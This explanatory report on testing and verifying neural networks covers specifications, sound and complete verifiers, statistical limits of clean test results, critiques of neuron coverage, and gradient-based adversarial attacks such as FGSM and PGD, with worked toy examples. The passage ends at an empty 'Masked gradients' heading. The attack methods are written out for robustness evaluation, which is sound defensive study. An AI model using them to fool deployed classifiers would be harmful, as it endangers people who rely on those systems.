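# Adversarial Testing and Formal Verification of Learned Models

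## What is the difference between testing a learned model and verifying it?

Adversarial testing and formal verification are two ways to find out whether a machine-learning model can fail on inputs its developers never tried. Developers choose a learned model's general form, and a training procedure adjusts its numerical settings until its outputs fit a large collection of examples. To judge the result, developers usually count the model's errors on a held-out test set, a set of examples that resemble the training data but were not used in training. This count estimates the model's average performance on the inputs it usually receives, but its performance on the least favourable input allowed can be much worse.

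*Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, by Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind (2019), gives an example from image recognition. A classifier labels a photograph as a three-toed sloth with more than 99% confidence. The researchers then add a faint pattern of calculated noise that changes no pixel by more than 0.0078. A person still sees a sloth, but the classifier labels the image as a race car, again with more than 99% confidence. The paper does not state the pixel scale, but on the usual one, from 0 for black to 1 for full brightness, 0.0078 is 2/255, or two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

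An adversarial example is an input constructed to make a model fail. Adversarial testing uses optimisation or learned guidance, instead of random sampling, to search for such failures. Verification attempts to prove that no input in a given set causes a failure.

### What a trained network computes

Most of the models in question are neural networks, and for the purposes of testing and verification a trained network is a function: numbers go in and numbers come out. An image enters as a list of pixel values. What comes out is a list of scores, one for each class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. Between the two lie layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns its input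 if positive and zero otherwise, so that ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. In the notation of Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, one layer computes

z(i+1) = ReLU(W(i) · z(i) + b(i)),

where z(i) is the list of numbers entering the layer, W(i) is its table of weights and b(i) its list of constants. The last layer leaves out the ReLU.

Anyone who has the weights can use this formula to compute the output for any input. The ReLUs make the largest output over a range of inputs harder to find, because each unit either passes on its sum or blocks it, depending on the input, and the function bends wherever a unit switches between the two. Without the ReLUs, the layers would collapse into a single weighted sum, and finding its largest value would be easy.

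### Specifications, input regions and failures

Kohli and colleagues define a bug, from a programmer's perspective, as any behaviour inconsistent with the specification. Looking for bugs in a network therefore requires a specification, a precise statement of which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) splits the specification into a condition on the input and a condition on the output. The inputs that meet the input condition make up the input region, and the network satisfies the specification if every input in that region produces an output that meets the output condition. A failure is an input in the region whose output breaks the output condition or, for a model that acts over many steps, a run that does so. A specific failure that has been found is called a counterexample, because it shows that the network does not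 satisfy the specification.

For the sloth, the region contains every image that differs from the photograph by at most 0.0078 in each pixel. The output condition is that the sloth score stays above every other class's score. The race-car image is a counterexample.

This is a modest requirement for an image classifier, because a stronger one is hard to specify. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) considers a module in a car that distinguishes humans from other objects. Nobody has a formula for "human" in terms of pixels, so researchers use closeness to a labelled photograph instead. In a 2017 blog post, *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, Goodfellow and Papernot explain that researchers choose small neighbourhoods because human observers agree that everything inside one deserves the same label. They concede that the choice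 is somewhat arbitrary, since the true region of sloth pictures, for example, is presumably larger and irregularly shaped. Seshia and colleagues would rather specify the whole system, for example by requiring the car to keep a minimum distance from every object. That requirement is easy to write down and does not mention the learned component.

### At least n failures, or at most n

Goodfellow and Papernot define testing as evaluating a system in several conditions and watching for defects, and verification as giving a convincing argument that it will behave properly across a very wide range of conditions. A tester who finds n failing inputs knows that at least n exist. A guarantee requires an upper bound on the number of failing inputs, usually zero. Passing more tests does not provide that bound, because an attacker can send inputs that the tester never tried. Goodfellow and Papernot quote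 Edsger Dijkstra's 1969 remark, recorded in the NATO Science Committee's *Software Engineering Techniques* (1970), that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs."

The remark is a little too strong. If a program has only finitely many possible inputs, trying them all is a proof, as the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out. Random testing can also provide a weaker guarantee, an upper bound on the error rate. Statistical learning theory gives bounds on how far the error rate is likely to rise on new inputs from the same source as the training data. Goodfellow and Papernot treat this theory as the verification counterpart of a test-set score, though they add that the bounds are often too conservative for engineers to use. Even a tight bound limits only the error rate, and a model that fails on one natural image in a billion has an excellent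 error rate but is still vulnerable to an attacker who can find that image.

The asymmetry also applies beyond image classifiers. In red-teaming, evaluators play the adversary against a general-purpose AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that finding no risks this way does not imply that the risks are low, since bugs frequently evade detection, particularly when the red team has limited access or resources. For agents, meaning language models that carry out tasks in many steps, *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) considers a statistical method for estimating rare failures and finds that it guarantees a lower bound on the probability of failure, when an upper bound is needed.

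Goodfellow and Papernot's post also presents CleverHans, a library of standard attacks, each of which is a particular procedure for searching for failures. They write that if a defence keeps high accuracy against one of these attacks, the test "conclusively shows that the defense is strong". By their own argument, it shows only that the defence withstood that attack.

Their 2017 conclusion that "so far we only know how to test" is out of date, because verification tools have competed every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the most recent competition, but still calls the verification of neural networks an open problem.

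### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1. It has two ReLU units and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
y = h1 + h2

The input region is a square, and the specification is an upper limit on y. We consider limits of 1.5, 2.5, and 3.5. Testing means picking points in the square and computing y at each one.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
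|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The point (0.8, 0.3) shows that the network can exceed the limit of 1.5, since the output there is 1.6, which anyone can check by repeating the calculation. Points that exceed the limit fill 9/64 of the square, so a random guess finds one about one time in seven. *Learning to Split* (2025) has a toy network that also has two inputs and two ReLUs. A single evaluation shows that its output can fall to −0.5 or below, since the point (0.3, 0.7) gives −0.6.

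For the limits of 2.5 and 3.5 the table contains no counterexample, and it contains no proof either. To see why, add one more term to y:

20 · ReLU(x1 − 0.85) − 40 · ReLU(x1 − 0.9) + 20 · ReLU(x1 − 0.95)

This term is zero except where x1 lies between 0.85 and 0.95, and it rises to a peak of 1 at x1 = 0.9. The altered network returns the same y at all six points in the table. At (0.9, 0) it returns 0.9 + 0.9 + 1 = 2.8, which breaks the limit of 2.5. Doubling the three multipliers raises the output there to 3.8, which also breaks the limit of 3.5. Any finite set of test points leaves gaps where a narrower and steeper spike would fit, so the values alone are compatible with both answers, however many points are tested.

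The original network's weights rule out a spike. The sum of two ReLUs equals the largest of four numbers: zero, the first unit's input, the second unit's input, and the sum of the two inputs. For this network the four numbers are 0, x1 + x2, x1 − x2 and 2 · x1. None of these can exceed 2 when x1 and x2 are between −1 and 1. So the true maximum of y is 2, reached at (1, 0), and the limits of 2.5 and 3.5 hold at all of the infinitely many points in the square.

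This is a small verification, because it reasons from the weights about all inputs at once without running the network on any particular one. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) similarly describes one family of methods as executing a network on an infinite set instead of a single input. The method with four numbers does not scale far on its own, because each additional ReLU in the layer doubles the length of the list.

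### Sound verifiers and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that attempts such proofs. It answers "holds", "violated" or "unknown". *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the usual definitions of soundness and completeness. A verifier is sound if every property it declares true is true. It is complete if it declares every true property true, in practice with the condition "given enough time". A verifier that answered "holds" for the limit of 1.5 on the small network would be unsound. One that answered "unknown" for the limit of 2.5, however long it ran, would be incomplete, but a user could still rely on its "holds" answers.

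Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve without the other. A program that answers "unknown" to every question is sound. Szász and colleagues observe that an adversarial search becomes complete if it answers "true" whenever it finds no failure. It then approves every true property, because there is no failure to find, along with an uncertain number of false ones. The DeepMind researchers described their verification method of that period as "sound but incomplete", meaning that it might fail to prove something true, but any bound it obtained was guaranteed to hold.

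Under the scoring rules that Ladner and colleagues report, a false assurance is much worse than a missing one. A tool earns 10 points for a correct "holds" or "violated", nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a counterexample. The organisers then run the network on it, and that one run can confirm the violation. They could hardly put the burden of proof on the other side, because no single run can confirm that a property holds.

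Papers define "complete" differently. *Hyperlyve* (2026) calls a verifier complete if every violation it reports is real. A verifier that always answers "unknown" meets this definition because it never reports a violation.

### Robust accuracy and certified accuracy

A specification like the one for the sloth covers a single photograph. To evaluate a classifier as a whole, researchers check the region around every image in a test set and report a percentage. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly and for which a given attack finds no failure in the surrounding region. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier proves that the region contains no failure.

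The share that anyone actually wants to know, that of the inputs that are truly safe, lies between these figures. If the verifier is sound, every input it certifies is safe, so certified accuracy cannot exceed the true share. And a safe input survives every attack, so the true share cannot exceed robust accuracy:

certified accuracy ≤ true share of safe inputs ≤ robust accuracy

The inputs in the gap are those that the attack could not break and the verifier could not prove safe.

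The gap between testing and verification depends a good deal on how the network was trained. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) compares two networks of the same design, one trained on adversarial examples and the other with an additional term that rewards provable bounds. The comparison uses CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and allows changes of up to 2/255 per pixel.

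| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| On adversarial examples | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| With provable bounds as well | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |

The true share is known to within 3.31 percentage points for the second network, but for the first it could be almost anything up to 72.41%. The figure of about 0% comes from a small trial in which the verifier proved none of the first ten images safe within a limit of 1,000 seconds. It reflects the verifier's limits and is not evidence that the network is fragile. The first network may well be the safer of the two, but nobody can show this, so a buyer who needs a guarantee would have to choose the second and lose more than nine points of ordinary accuracy.

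Certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the model. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (2026) tested one digit-recognition network and certified 14% of inputs with a method that needs little computation, 22% with one that needs more and 36% with the two combined, against an upper limit of 48%. Measured robust accuracy likewise depends on the attack. A stronger attack finds more failures and so gives a lower, more accurate figure, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains. That paper uses "robust accuracy" only for the true share of inputs on which the model is robust, while Maleki and colleagues use it for the share that a verifier has proved, so a published percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which quantity it is.

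Stronger attacks narrow the gap from above, tighter proofs narrow it from below, and a change in training can produce a network whose gap is small to begin with. In 2019, Kohli and colleagues proposed working on all three together, which they called adversarial testing, formal verification and robust learning. They also wanted publicly available tools, which they thought would require "some degree of standardisation".

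## Why can a model pass its held-out test and still fail badly?

A held-out test can miss a serious failure for two reasons. The failing inputs may be so rare that a test set of ordinary size contains none of them. Or they may be rare in the test set but common in use, because the inputs the model receives after release differ from the ones its developers sampled. More test data helps with the first problem, up to a point, but it helps with the second only if it reflects the inputs the model receives in use.

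### How much a clean test proves

Suppose that a model fails on a fraction p of the inputs it receives, and that a tester draws n inputs independently from the same source. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability

(1 − p)^n.

The output of the small network with two ReLU units exceeds the limit of 1.5 on 9/64 of the square. The probability that twenty random points all miss this region is (55/64)^20, or about 4.8%.

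In practice nobody knows p, and the tester has to reason backwards from a clean result. The usual convention is to ask how large p could be before a clean run would have a chance of less than 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This is an upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher, at least 95% of such tests would have included at least one failure. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

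With 10,000 test images, the bound is 0.03%, or about one failure in 3,300 inputs. Hardly any classifier makes no errors on a test that size, but the bound also applies to any particular kind of error that did not occur, such as mistaking a pedestrian for empty road. A service that processes a million images a day could make that mistake 300 times a day, and that rate would still be consistent with the test result.

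If a car's crash rate must be at most one per 100 million miles, then 3/n must equal 1/100,000,000, so the developers need 300 million miles without a crash. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each covering 100,000 miles a year, would take three years to drive that far. A single crash raises the requirement to about 474 million miles, since the bound after one failure is roughly 4.74/n. The miles also count for only one version of the software, because an update can introduce a failure that the previous version did not have. The tests must also be independent, so 10,000 video frames from one drive provide far less evidence than 10,000 frames from separate drives.

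### Ultra-high reliability

Specialists in safety-critical software had worked through this problem by the early 1990s. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that requirements of fewer than 10^-9 failures per hour for some systems prompted their earlier work. By the rule above, demonstrating such a rate takes three billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years for one copy of the system, or 340 years for a thousand copies running in parallel. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), the earlier paper, observed that such requirements often lie near or beyond the state of the art, and that demonstrating the reliability is more often the obstacle than achieving it.

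Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), reached a similar conclusion at NASA and ruled out two ways around it. Reliability growth models extrapolate from the falling failure rate as engineers remove bugs, but they found that these models still require excessive testing. Fault-tolerant software runs several separately written versions side by side, on the assumption that they fail independently. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, independence implies that they fail together once in 10 billion hours. But if just one in a thousand of the first version's failures also affects the second, they fail together once in 100 million hours, a hundred times as often. Showing by experiment that the overlap is smaller than that takes a similarly infeasible amount of testing.

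*IEC 61508*, an international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing of software at its most demanding safety level. But according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, another part of the standard recognises that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate with such testing.

These arguments apply only to evidence from testing. They do not rule out other evidence, such as a proof about the code. Many uses of learned models also do not need a failure rate anywhere near 10^-9. For example, a photo search that fails once in 3,000 queries is still good.

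### When the test inputs come from somewhere else

The 3/n bound assumes that the tests come from the same distribution as the inputs in use. A distribution here means a rule for how often each input turns up. Call the test distribution P, the distribution in use Q, and the set of inputs on which the model fails F. A held-out test estimates P(F), the share of test-like inputs that fail, while users experience Q(F). If no input is more than w times as common in use as in testing, then

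Q(F) ≤ w · P(F).

When w is 1, the test result carries over unchanged. A driving model that fails on every foggy scene and on nothing else has a test accuracy of 99.9% if one test image in 1,000 shows fog. In a month when half of all scenes are foggy, w rises to 500 and the model fails half the time.

No useful w exists when an attacker chooses the inputs. The noise pattern that made the model label the sloth a race car almost never occurs in ordinary photographs, so its probability under P is effectively zero, but an attacker can send it every time.

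The error bounds of statistical learning theory do not close this gap. For example, Hoeffding's inequality implies that, for a fixed model and n held-out examples, the true error rate exceeds the measured one by at most √(ln 20 / 2n), with 95% confidence. For 10,000 examples, that is 1.2 percentage points. But both error rates are averages over P, so even with unlimited data, the developers would know P(F) exactly and nothing about Q(F). A bound for Q requires an assumption about how far Q can differ from P, such as a value for w, and the test data cannot supply that assumption.

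Goodfellow and Papernot ask whether any model could be both fully accurate and fully robust. Under the "no free lunch" theorem of learning theory, all classification algorithms have the same accuracy on new points when averaged over every possible dataset. Goodfellow and Papernot leave open whether a similar limit holds against an attacker. The theorem's average includes datasets in which a tiny change to the input alters the correct answer, but the usual adversarial setting excludes them.

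Changes in the environment can cause such failures without any attacker. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) mention a Google self-driving car that hit a bus it had expected to yield, and a Tesla on autopilot that failed to recognise a white trailer against a bright sky. They write that neither situation was in the company's test set, but give no source for this. In their own experiments, a steering network correctly turned left at a bend but turned right into the guardrail when the same image was slightly darker. The steering networks in their study scored above 99.9% on held-out road images. That score is one minus the mean squared steering error, so it can stay high despite a few terrible decisions.

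Kohli and colleagues report that agents navigating simulated mazes matched human performance on average but never found the goal in some surprisingly simple ones. Random sampling almost never produced these mazes, so the researchers had to search for them.

### Coverage, from code to neurons

Software engineers cannot test every input, so they also measure code coverage, the share of a program's statements that at least one test runs. If a faulty line never runs, no test can reveal the fault. Pei and colleagues give the example of a program that misbehaves only when its input is one particular number, which random tests will almost certainly miss. A coverage report would at least show that the faulty branch never ran.

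Code coverage is useless for a neural network, because the same few lines of arithmetic run for every input. In *DeepXplore*, ten random inputs were enough to run 100% of the code for all fifteen networks in the study. The learned behaviour is in the weights, so Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons, meaning the network's units, instead of lines:

1. Choose a threshold t.
2. Run every test and record the output of every neuron, rescaled where necessary so that layers are comparable.
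3. Count a neuron as covered if its output exceeds t on at least one test.
4. Divide the number of covered neurons by the total number.

(The paper's formula requires the neuron to exceed t on all tests, which contradicts the text and appears to be a mistake.) With the same ten random inputs, neuron coverage never went above 34%, and for three large image classifiers it was between 0.3% and 1.5%.

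The small network described earlier outputs h1 + h2. With an activation threshold of zero, the points (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) activate h1 but never h2, so coverage is 50%. Since h2 was zero in every test, the tests haven't checked anything that depends on it, just as software tests don't check code they never run. If the output were h1 + 1000 · h2, the three results would be the same, but the output at (1, 0) would be 1,001 instead of 2. Low coverage therefore helps identify what the tests have left out.

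High coverage is much less informative. The point (0.6, −0.4) activates both units, which gives 100% coverage. The output there is 1.2, within the limit of 1.5, but the output exceeds that limit over almost a seventh of the square. The network with the added spike has five ReLUs, and the point (1, 0) activates all of them. The output there is 2, and testing only that point misses the violation at (0.9, 0), where the output is 2.8.

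Neuron coverage also depends heavily on the threshold, so a coverage figure can't be interpreted without it. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, measured coverage on unaltered test images at several thresholds. For DenseNet121, an image classifier with 563,210 neurons, coverage was 96.46% at a threshold of 0 and 0.16% at 0.75.

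### What DeepXplore found

DeepXplore is a program that generates tests. It starts from an input on which several networks agree, such as an image that three digit classifiers all label as an 8. It then adjusts the input step by step to lower one network's score for that answer while keeping the others' scores high. At the same time, it tries to activate a neuron that no earlier test has activated. If the networks end up disagreeing, at least one of them must be wrong, and nobody has to label the image by hand. The method's weakness, as Marijan and Gotlieb (2022) note in *Software Testing for Machine Learning*, is that separate implementations can share the same error. Butler and Finelli raised much the same objection to fault-tolerant software.

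From 2,000 starting inputs per network, the program found between 789 and 2,000 inputs that caused disagreement, so it clearly finds faults. To test whether the coverage goal contributes to this, Pei and colleagues switched the goal on and off in three runs on handwritten digits. With the goal on, coverage rose by little more than one percentage point and the number of disagreements fell by 10 to 14%. They consider the loss acceptable because the inputs became more diverse, and many disagreements can come from a single underlying fault. But they measured diversity as the distance between each new image and its starting image, which rose by 7 to 30%. The program could only brighten or darken the images in this experiment, so the greater distance shows that brightness changed more, but not that the tests reached different faults.

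Another result from *DeepXplore* is evidence against treating neuron coverage as a sign that testing is complete. The full test set for its three detectors of malicious PDF files reached 100% neuron coverage. Starting from files in that set, *DeepXplore* still found between 789 and 1,253 inputs per network on which the detectors disagreed.

### Finer measures

Later researchers concluded that neuron coverage is too easy to satisfy and proposed stricter measures. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) compares the main ones and provides DNNCov, a tool that calculates them.

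| Measure | What the tests have to reach |
|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage | each of k equal sections of the range of values a neuron took in training |
| Neuron boundary coverage | values below and above that range |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | values above that range only |
| Top-k neuron coverage | for each neuron, a place among the k most active in its layer |
| MC/DC for networks | for features in adjacent layers, a case where changing the first alone changes the second |

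In the small network, h1 and h2 both range from 0 to 2. If we divide each range into four sections and count a value on a border in the upper section, the six test points in the table from the report's first section reach two sections of h1 and three of h2. Coverage therefore falls from 2 out of 2 neurons to 5 out of 8 sections.

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) comes from ordinary software testing, where it requires tests showing that each condition can change a decision on its own. *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2019) adapts it into four criteria for neural networks. Marijan and Gotlieb report that an earlier version of that work showed that testers can easily reach full neuron coverage on a network that remains vulnerable to trivial adversarial examples. Other measures look beyond neuron activity. Surprise adequacy rates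 a test by how unlike the training data it is. *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020) measures coverage according to the importance of a network's components and reports that this helps to assess how varied a test set is.

### Does higher coverage find more faults?

Harel-Canada and colleagues ran the largest of the critical studies. They took two standard attacks, added a term that rewards spreading activity across neurons, and tried seven weights for it, from zero to 100,000. Applying these attacks to eight networks for digits, small photographs and steering produced 2,095 test suites of 100 images each. For each network, attack and threshold, they calculated the correlation between a suite's coverage and the share of its images that fooled the network.

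Only two of the 64 correlations were strongly positive (at least 0.7), and 33 were negative. The two strong correlations, 0.76 and 0.75, came from the same digit network under the same attack. Under the other attack, that network's correlations at the same thresholds were −0.16 and −0.10. As the weight on coverage rose from zero to its maximum, the attacks' average success rate fell from 65% to 35%.

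The fall in success is weaker evidence against coverage than it looks, because an attack with two goals will usually do worse at each, whatever the second goal is. The result is stronger evidence against maximising coverage during a search than against measuring it afterwards. Harel-Canada and colleagues say that they found a lack of correlation and do not claim that coverage is useless.

Their study also shows how a search can raise coverage without testing the network any better. Images of the digit 8 tend to activate more neurons than images of other digits. When the researchers altered a balanced set of digits to raise its coverage by about 40%, the network labelled 45% of them as 8. They also ran *DeepXplore* and a similar tool, DeepTest, and found that many of the generated driving scenes were completely white but kept their original steering labels. No driver could steer from a white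 image, so an error on one is weak evidence of a fault in the network.

Smaller studies reach similar conclusions. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), a short exploratory paper, reports that adversarial examples are spread throughout the fine divisions that these coverage measures create, while natural examples are sparse. It attributes the faults found in earlier work to the adversarial search rather than to coverage. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its finding in its title. In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020), Yan, Tao and colleagues retrained models on tests from DeepHunter, a coverage-driven generator. According to the summary in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), the models'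 quality did not rise with coverage, and DeepHunter was less effective than an ordinary gradient attack.

One reply is that early measures of neuron coverage counted the wrong thing. Pei and colleagues had assumed that each neuron detects its own feature, but Harel-Canada and colleagues point to images of what activates a single neuron, which can show cats, foxes and cars mixed together. NLC, a measure from 2023, therefore looks at how the neurons in a layer vary together across the test set. A critical review from 2026, *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, objects that NLC can fall when a test is added and can change when the tests are reordered, though a coverage measure should do neither. If so, a rise in NLC need not mean that the tests have reached anything new.

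### Language models

None of the measures above comes close to showing whether every possible case has been tested, even for small image classifiers. Supporters still make the analogy with code in strong terms. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) describes coverage as a way to determine from neuron activity whether the input has passed through "all possible cases".

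For language models, the most direct evidence comes from *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), which tested established and recent coverage measures on models such as BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA. Inputs that cause errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs that merely contain noise, which suggests that coverage reflects how novel an input is and hardly reflects whether the model fails on it. Using coverage to guide test generation produced slightly more adversarial examples (4.56% more according to the abstract, 3.35% according to the introduction). Coverage was better as a measure of variety, tracking the diversity of the test set's distribution in 26 of 33 configurations and the balance of its categories in 30.

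The variety result agrees with one from *DeepXplore*, where two images of the same digit shared an average of 74 of about 84 active neurons, while two images of different digits shared 46. A developer can therefore use a coverage tool to detect when a test set is too uniform. For large language models, even this use may not justify the computation. Ren and colleagues advise weighing the computation against the small benefit, and their models are very small by 2026 standards.

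*RACC* (2026), a proposal for testing the safety of language models, argues that neuron-level measures are impractical for models that large. It instead uses directions in the model's internal activity, the kinds of directions researchers also use to steer a model's behaviour. There are far fewer of these to count than neurons, and they relate more closely to safety. The developers claim that this makes the measure both practical to compute and relevant to safety, but even if it does, a high score may not predict fewer failures after release.

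### What a coverage figure would have to mean

Coverage could support a claim of safety only if one passing test in a unit meant that every other input in that unit would pass too. Full coverage without a failure would then amount to a proof, and 90% coverage would leave a known set of units unchecked.

Neurons do not meet this condition because the same neuron can be active on both safe and unsafe inputs. Harel-Canada and colleagues give the example of a driving network with one neuron for vehicles and another for stop signs. A single image containing a vehicle and a stop sign covers both neurons, but leaves untested the cases where only one or neither is present. Counting combinations is more demanding, but n neurons have up to 2^n on-off patterns, or about 4.5 quadrillion for the smallest network in *DeepXplore*, which has 52 neurons.

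Even tests that cover every on-off pattern can miss a violation. In the network with the spike, the violation lies between x1 = 0.88 and x1 = 0.92. Tests at (0.86, 0) and (0.94, 0) have the same on-off patterns as the violations on either side of the peak, but their outputs are 1.92 and 2.08, well within the limit of 2.5. Ruling out a violation requires verification, which means bounding the output over the whole of each pattern's region.

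A weaker claim would be statistical, for example that test sets with higher coverage tend to leave fewer failures undiscovered. Researchers would have to show this for test sets of equal size, with the same search method, and on networks that played no part in choosing the coverage measure. To turn coverage into a failure rate, they would also need to know how often each unit occurs in use, which depends on the unknown Q. So far, higher coverage has gone with finding more faults in some cases and fewer in others, so a developer with a new network cannot tell in advance which to expect.

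## How does adversarial search find bad inputs, and what does it show when it finds none?

An adversarial search uses the network itself to calculate which small change to an input would bring the output closer to a failure, makes that change, and repeats. Coverage measures, by contrast, record which parts of a network the tests have activated but do not indicate where a failure might be. If an adversarial search finds no failure, either the region of inputs it searched is safe or the search was too weak. Researchers have repeatedly concluded that a model was safe when their search was too weak to find its failures.

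### The loss and its gradient

The search needs a number to increase. For the small network with two ReLUs, where the specification is an upper limit on y, that number is y itself. For a classifier it is a loss, which measures how badly the network does on an image. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss,

L = −ln p,

where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. (A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities.) The loss is 0.01 when p is 0.99 and 2.3 when p is 0.1. Training adjusts the weights to make the loss small, while an attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to make it large.

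A search that maximises cross-entropy can miss a wrong answer, because a right answer sometimes has a higher loss. Suppose there are three classes, and at one point in the region the classifier gives the correct class 0.40 and the others 0.30 each. The answer is right, and the loss is 0.92. At another point it gives the correct class 0.45 and the others 0.50 and 0.05. The answer is wrong, but the loss is only 0.80, so the search would choose the first point. The margin loss, which is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class, avoids this problem because it is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack, and found that many evaluations had used inconsistent losses.

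The gradient, written ∇L, lists the slope of the loss with respect to each input number. For small changes the loss behaves almost like a straight line, so changing pixel i by δ raises the loss by about δ times the slope for that pixel. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the largest rise comes from moving every pixel by the full ε in the direction of its slope:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x)).

This is the fast gradient sign method, and it takes only one gradient calculation. The loss rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of the slopes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so many changes too small to notice can add up to a large effect. Goodfellow and Papernot warned in 2017 that a model that withstands this method may still fail under slower attacks.

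### Projected gradient descent

The straight-line approximation gets worse further from the starting image, so an attack usually does better with several short steps and a new gradient at each one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this with the update

x(i+1) = Proj(x(i) + α · sign(∇L(x(i)))).

Here α is the step size, and Proj moves the point back into the input region if the step has left it. When the region limits the change to each pixel, Proj sets any pixel that has changed too much to the nearest allowed value. The search starts at a random point in the region, and testers often repeat it from other random points (random restarts). Although the attack is called projected gradient descent, it takes steps to increase the loss.

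In an example on the small network, the search starts at (0.2, 0.1) with a step size of 0.5. Both ReLUs are active there, so y = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2 · x1, and the gradient is (2, 0).

| Point | y | Gradient | Next point |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.1) | 0.4 | (2, 0) | (0.7, 0.1) |
| (0.7, 0.1) | 1.4 | (2, 0) | (1, 0.1) |
| (1, 0.1) | 2 | (2, 0) | (1, 0.1) |

The second step leads to (1.2, 0.1), outside the square, and the projection moves it back to (1, 0.1). The output there is 2, which refutes the claim that y never exceeds 1.5. A one-step attack of the same size would have stopped at an output of 1.4 and found no counterexample.

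The step size can determine whether the search finds a bad input. The altered version of this network has a spike where the output reaches 2.8 at x1 = 0.9, above the limit of 2.5. Starting from (0.2, 0.1), a search with steps of 0.5 moves to x1 = 0.7 and then to the edge, skipping the spike. With steps of 0.04, the search reaches x1 = 0.88, where the output is 2.36, and then 0.92, where it is 2.44. At 0.92 the output increases to the left, so the search keeps alternating between these two points and never exceeds 2.5. A step of 0.02 from either point would reach the peak.

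### A search that never moves

When PGD starts at (−0.5, 0) on the small network, it never moves. Both sums are −0.5, so both ReLUs return zero, and they still return zero after any tiny change. The gradient is therefore (0, 0). After 1,000 steps, the search has tried only one input, where y is 0. A tester who sees only "1,000 steps, no violation" would wrongly conclude that the limit of 1.5 holds.

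The gradient is zero in a triangle that fills a quarter of the square. From almost anywhere else, steps of 0.5 reach the right-hand edge, where y is 2, in at most four moves. A single random start finds a violation with probability 75%, and the chance that ten independent starts all fail is about one in a million. Five random guesses take about as many runs of the network as one such search and find a violation with probability 53%. The gradient's advantage is small in two dimensions but very large for an image with thousands of pixels, where random noise almost never points in a harmful direction.

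A tester can also search without gradients. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, use a method called SPSA. It picks a random direction, runs the network at two points a short distance forwards and backwards along it, and estimates the slope from the difference in output. From (−0.5, 0), moving both inputs up by 0.5 gives y = 0.5, and moving both down gives 0. Moving x1 up and x2 down also gives 0.5, and the reverse gives 0. The two estimates average to a slope of (0.5, 0), and three steps of 0.5 to the right reach (1, 0), where y is 2. The method works here because it measures the output at some distance, while the gradient describes only the immediate surroundings. Uesato and colleagues note that SPSA is orders of magnitude less efficient than gradient search when the gradients are useful.

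### Masked gradients

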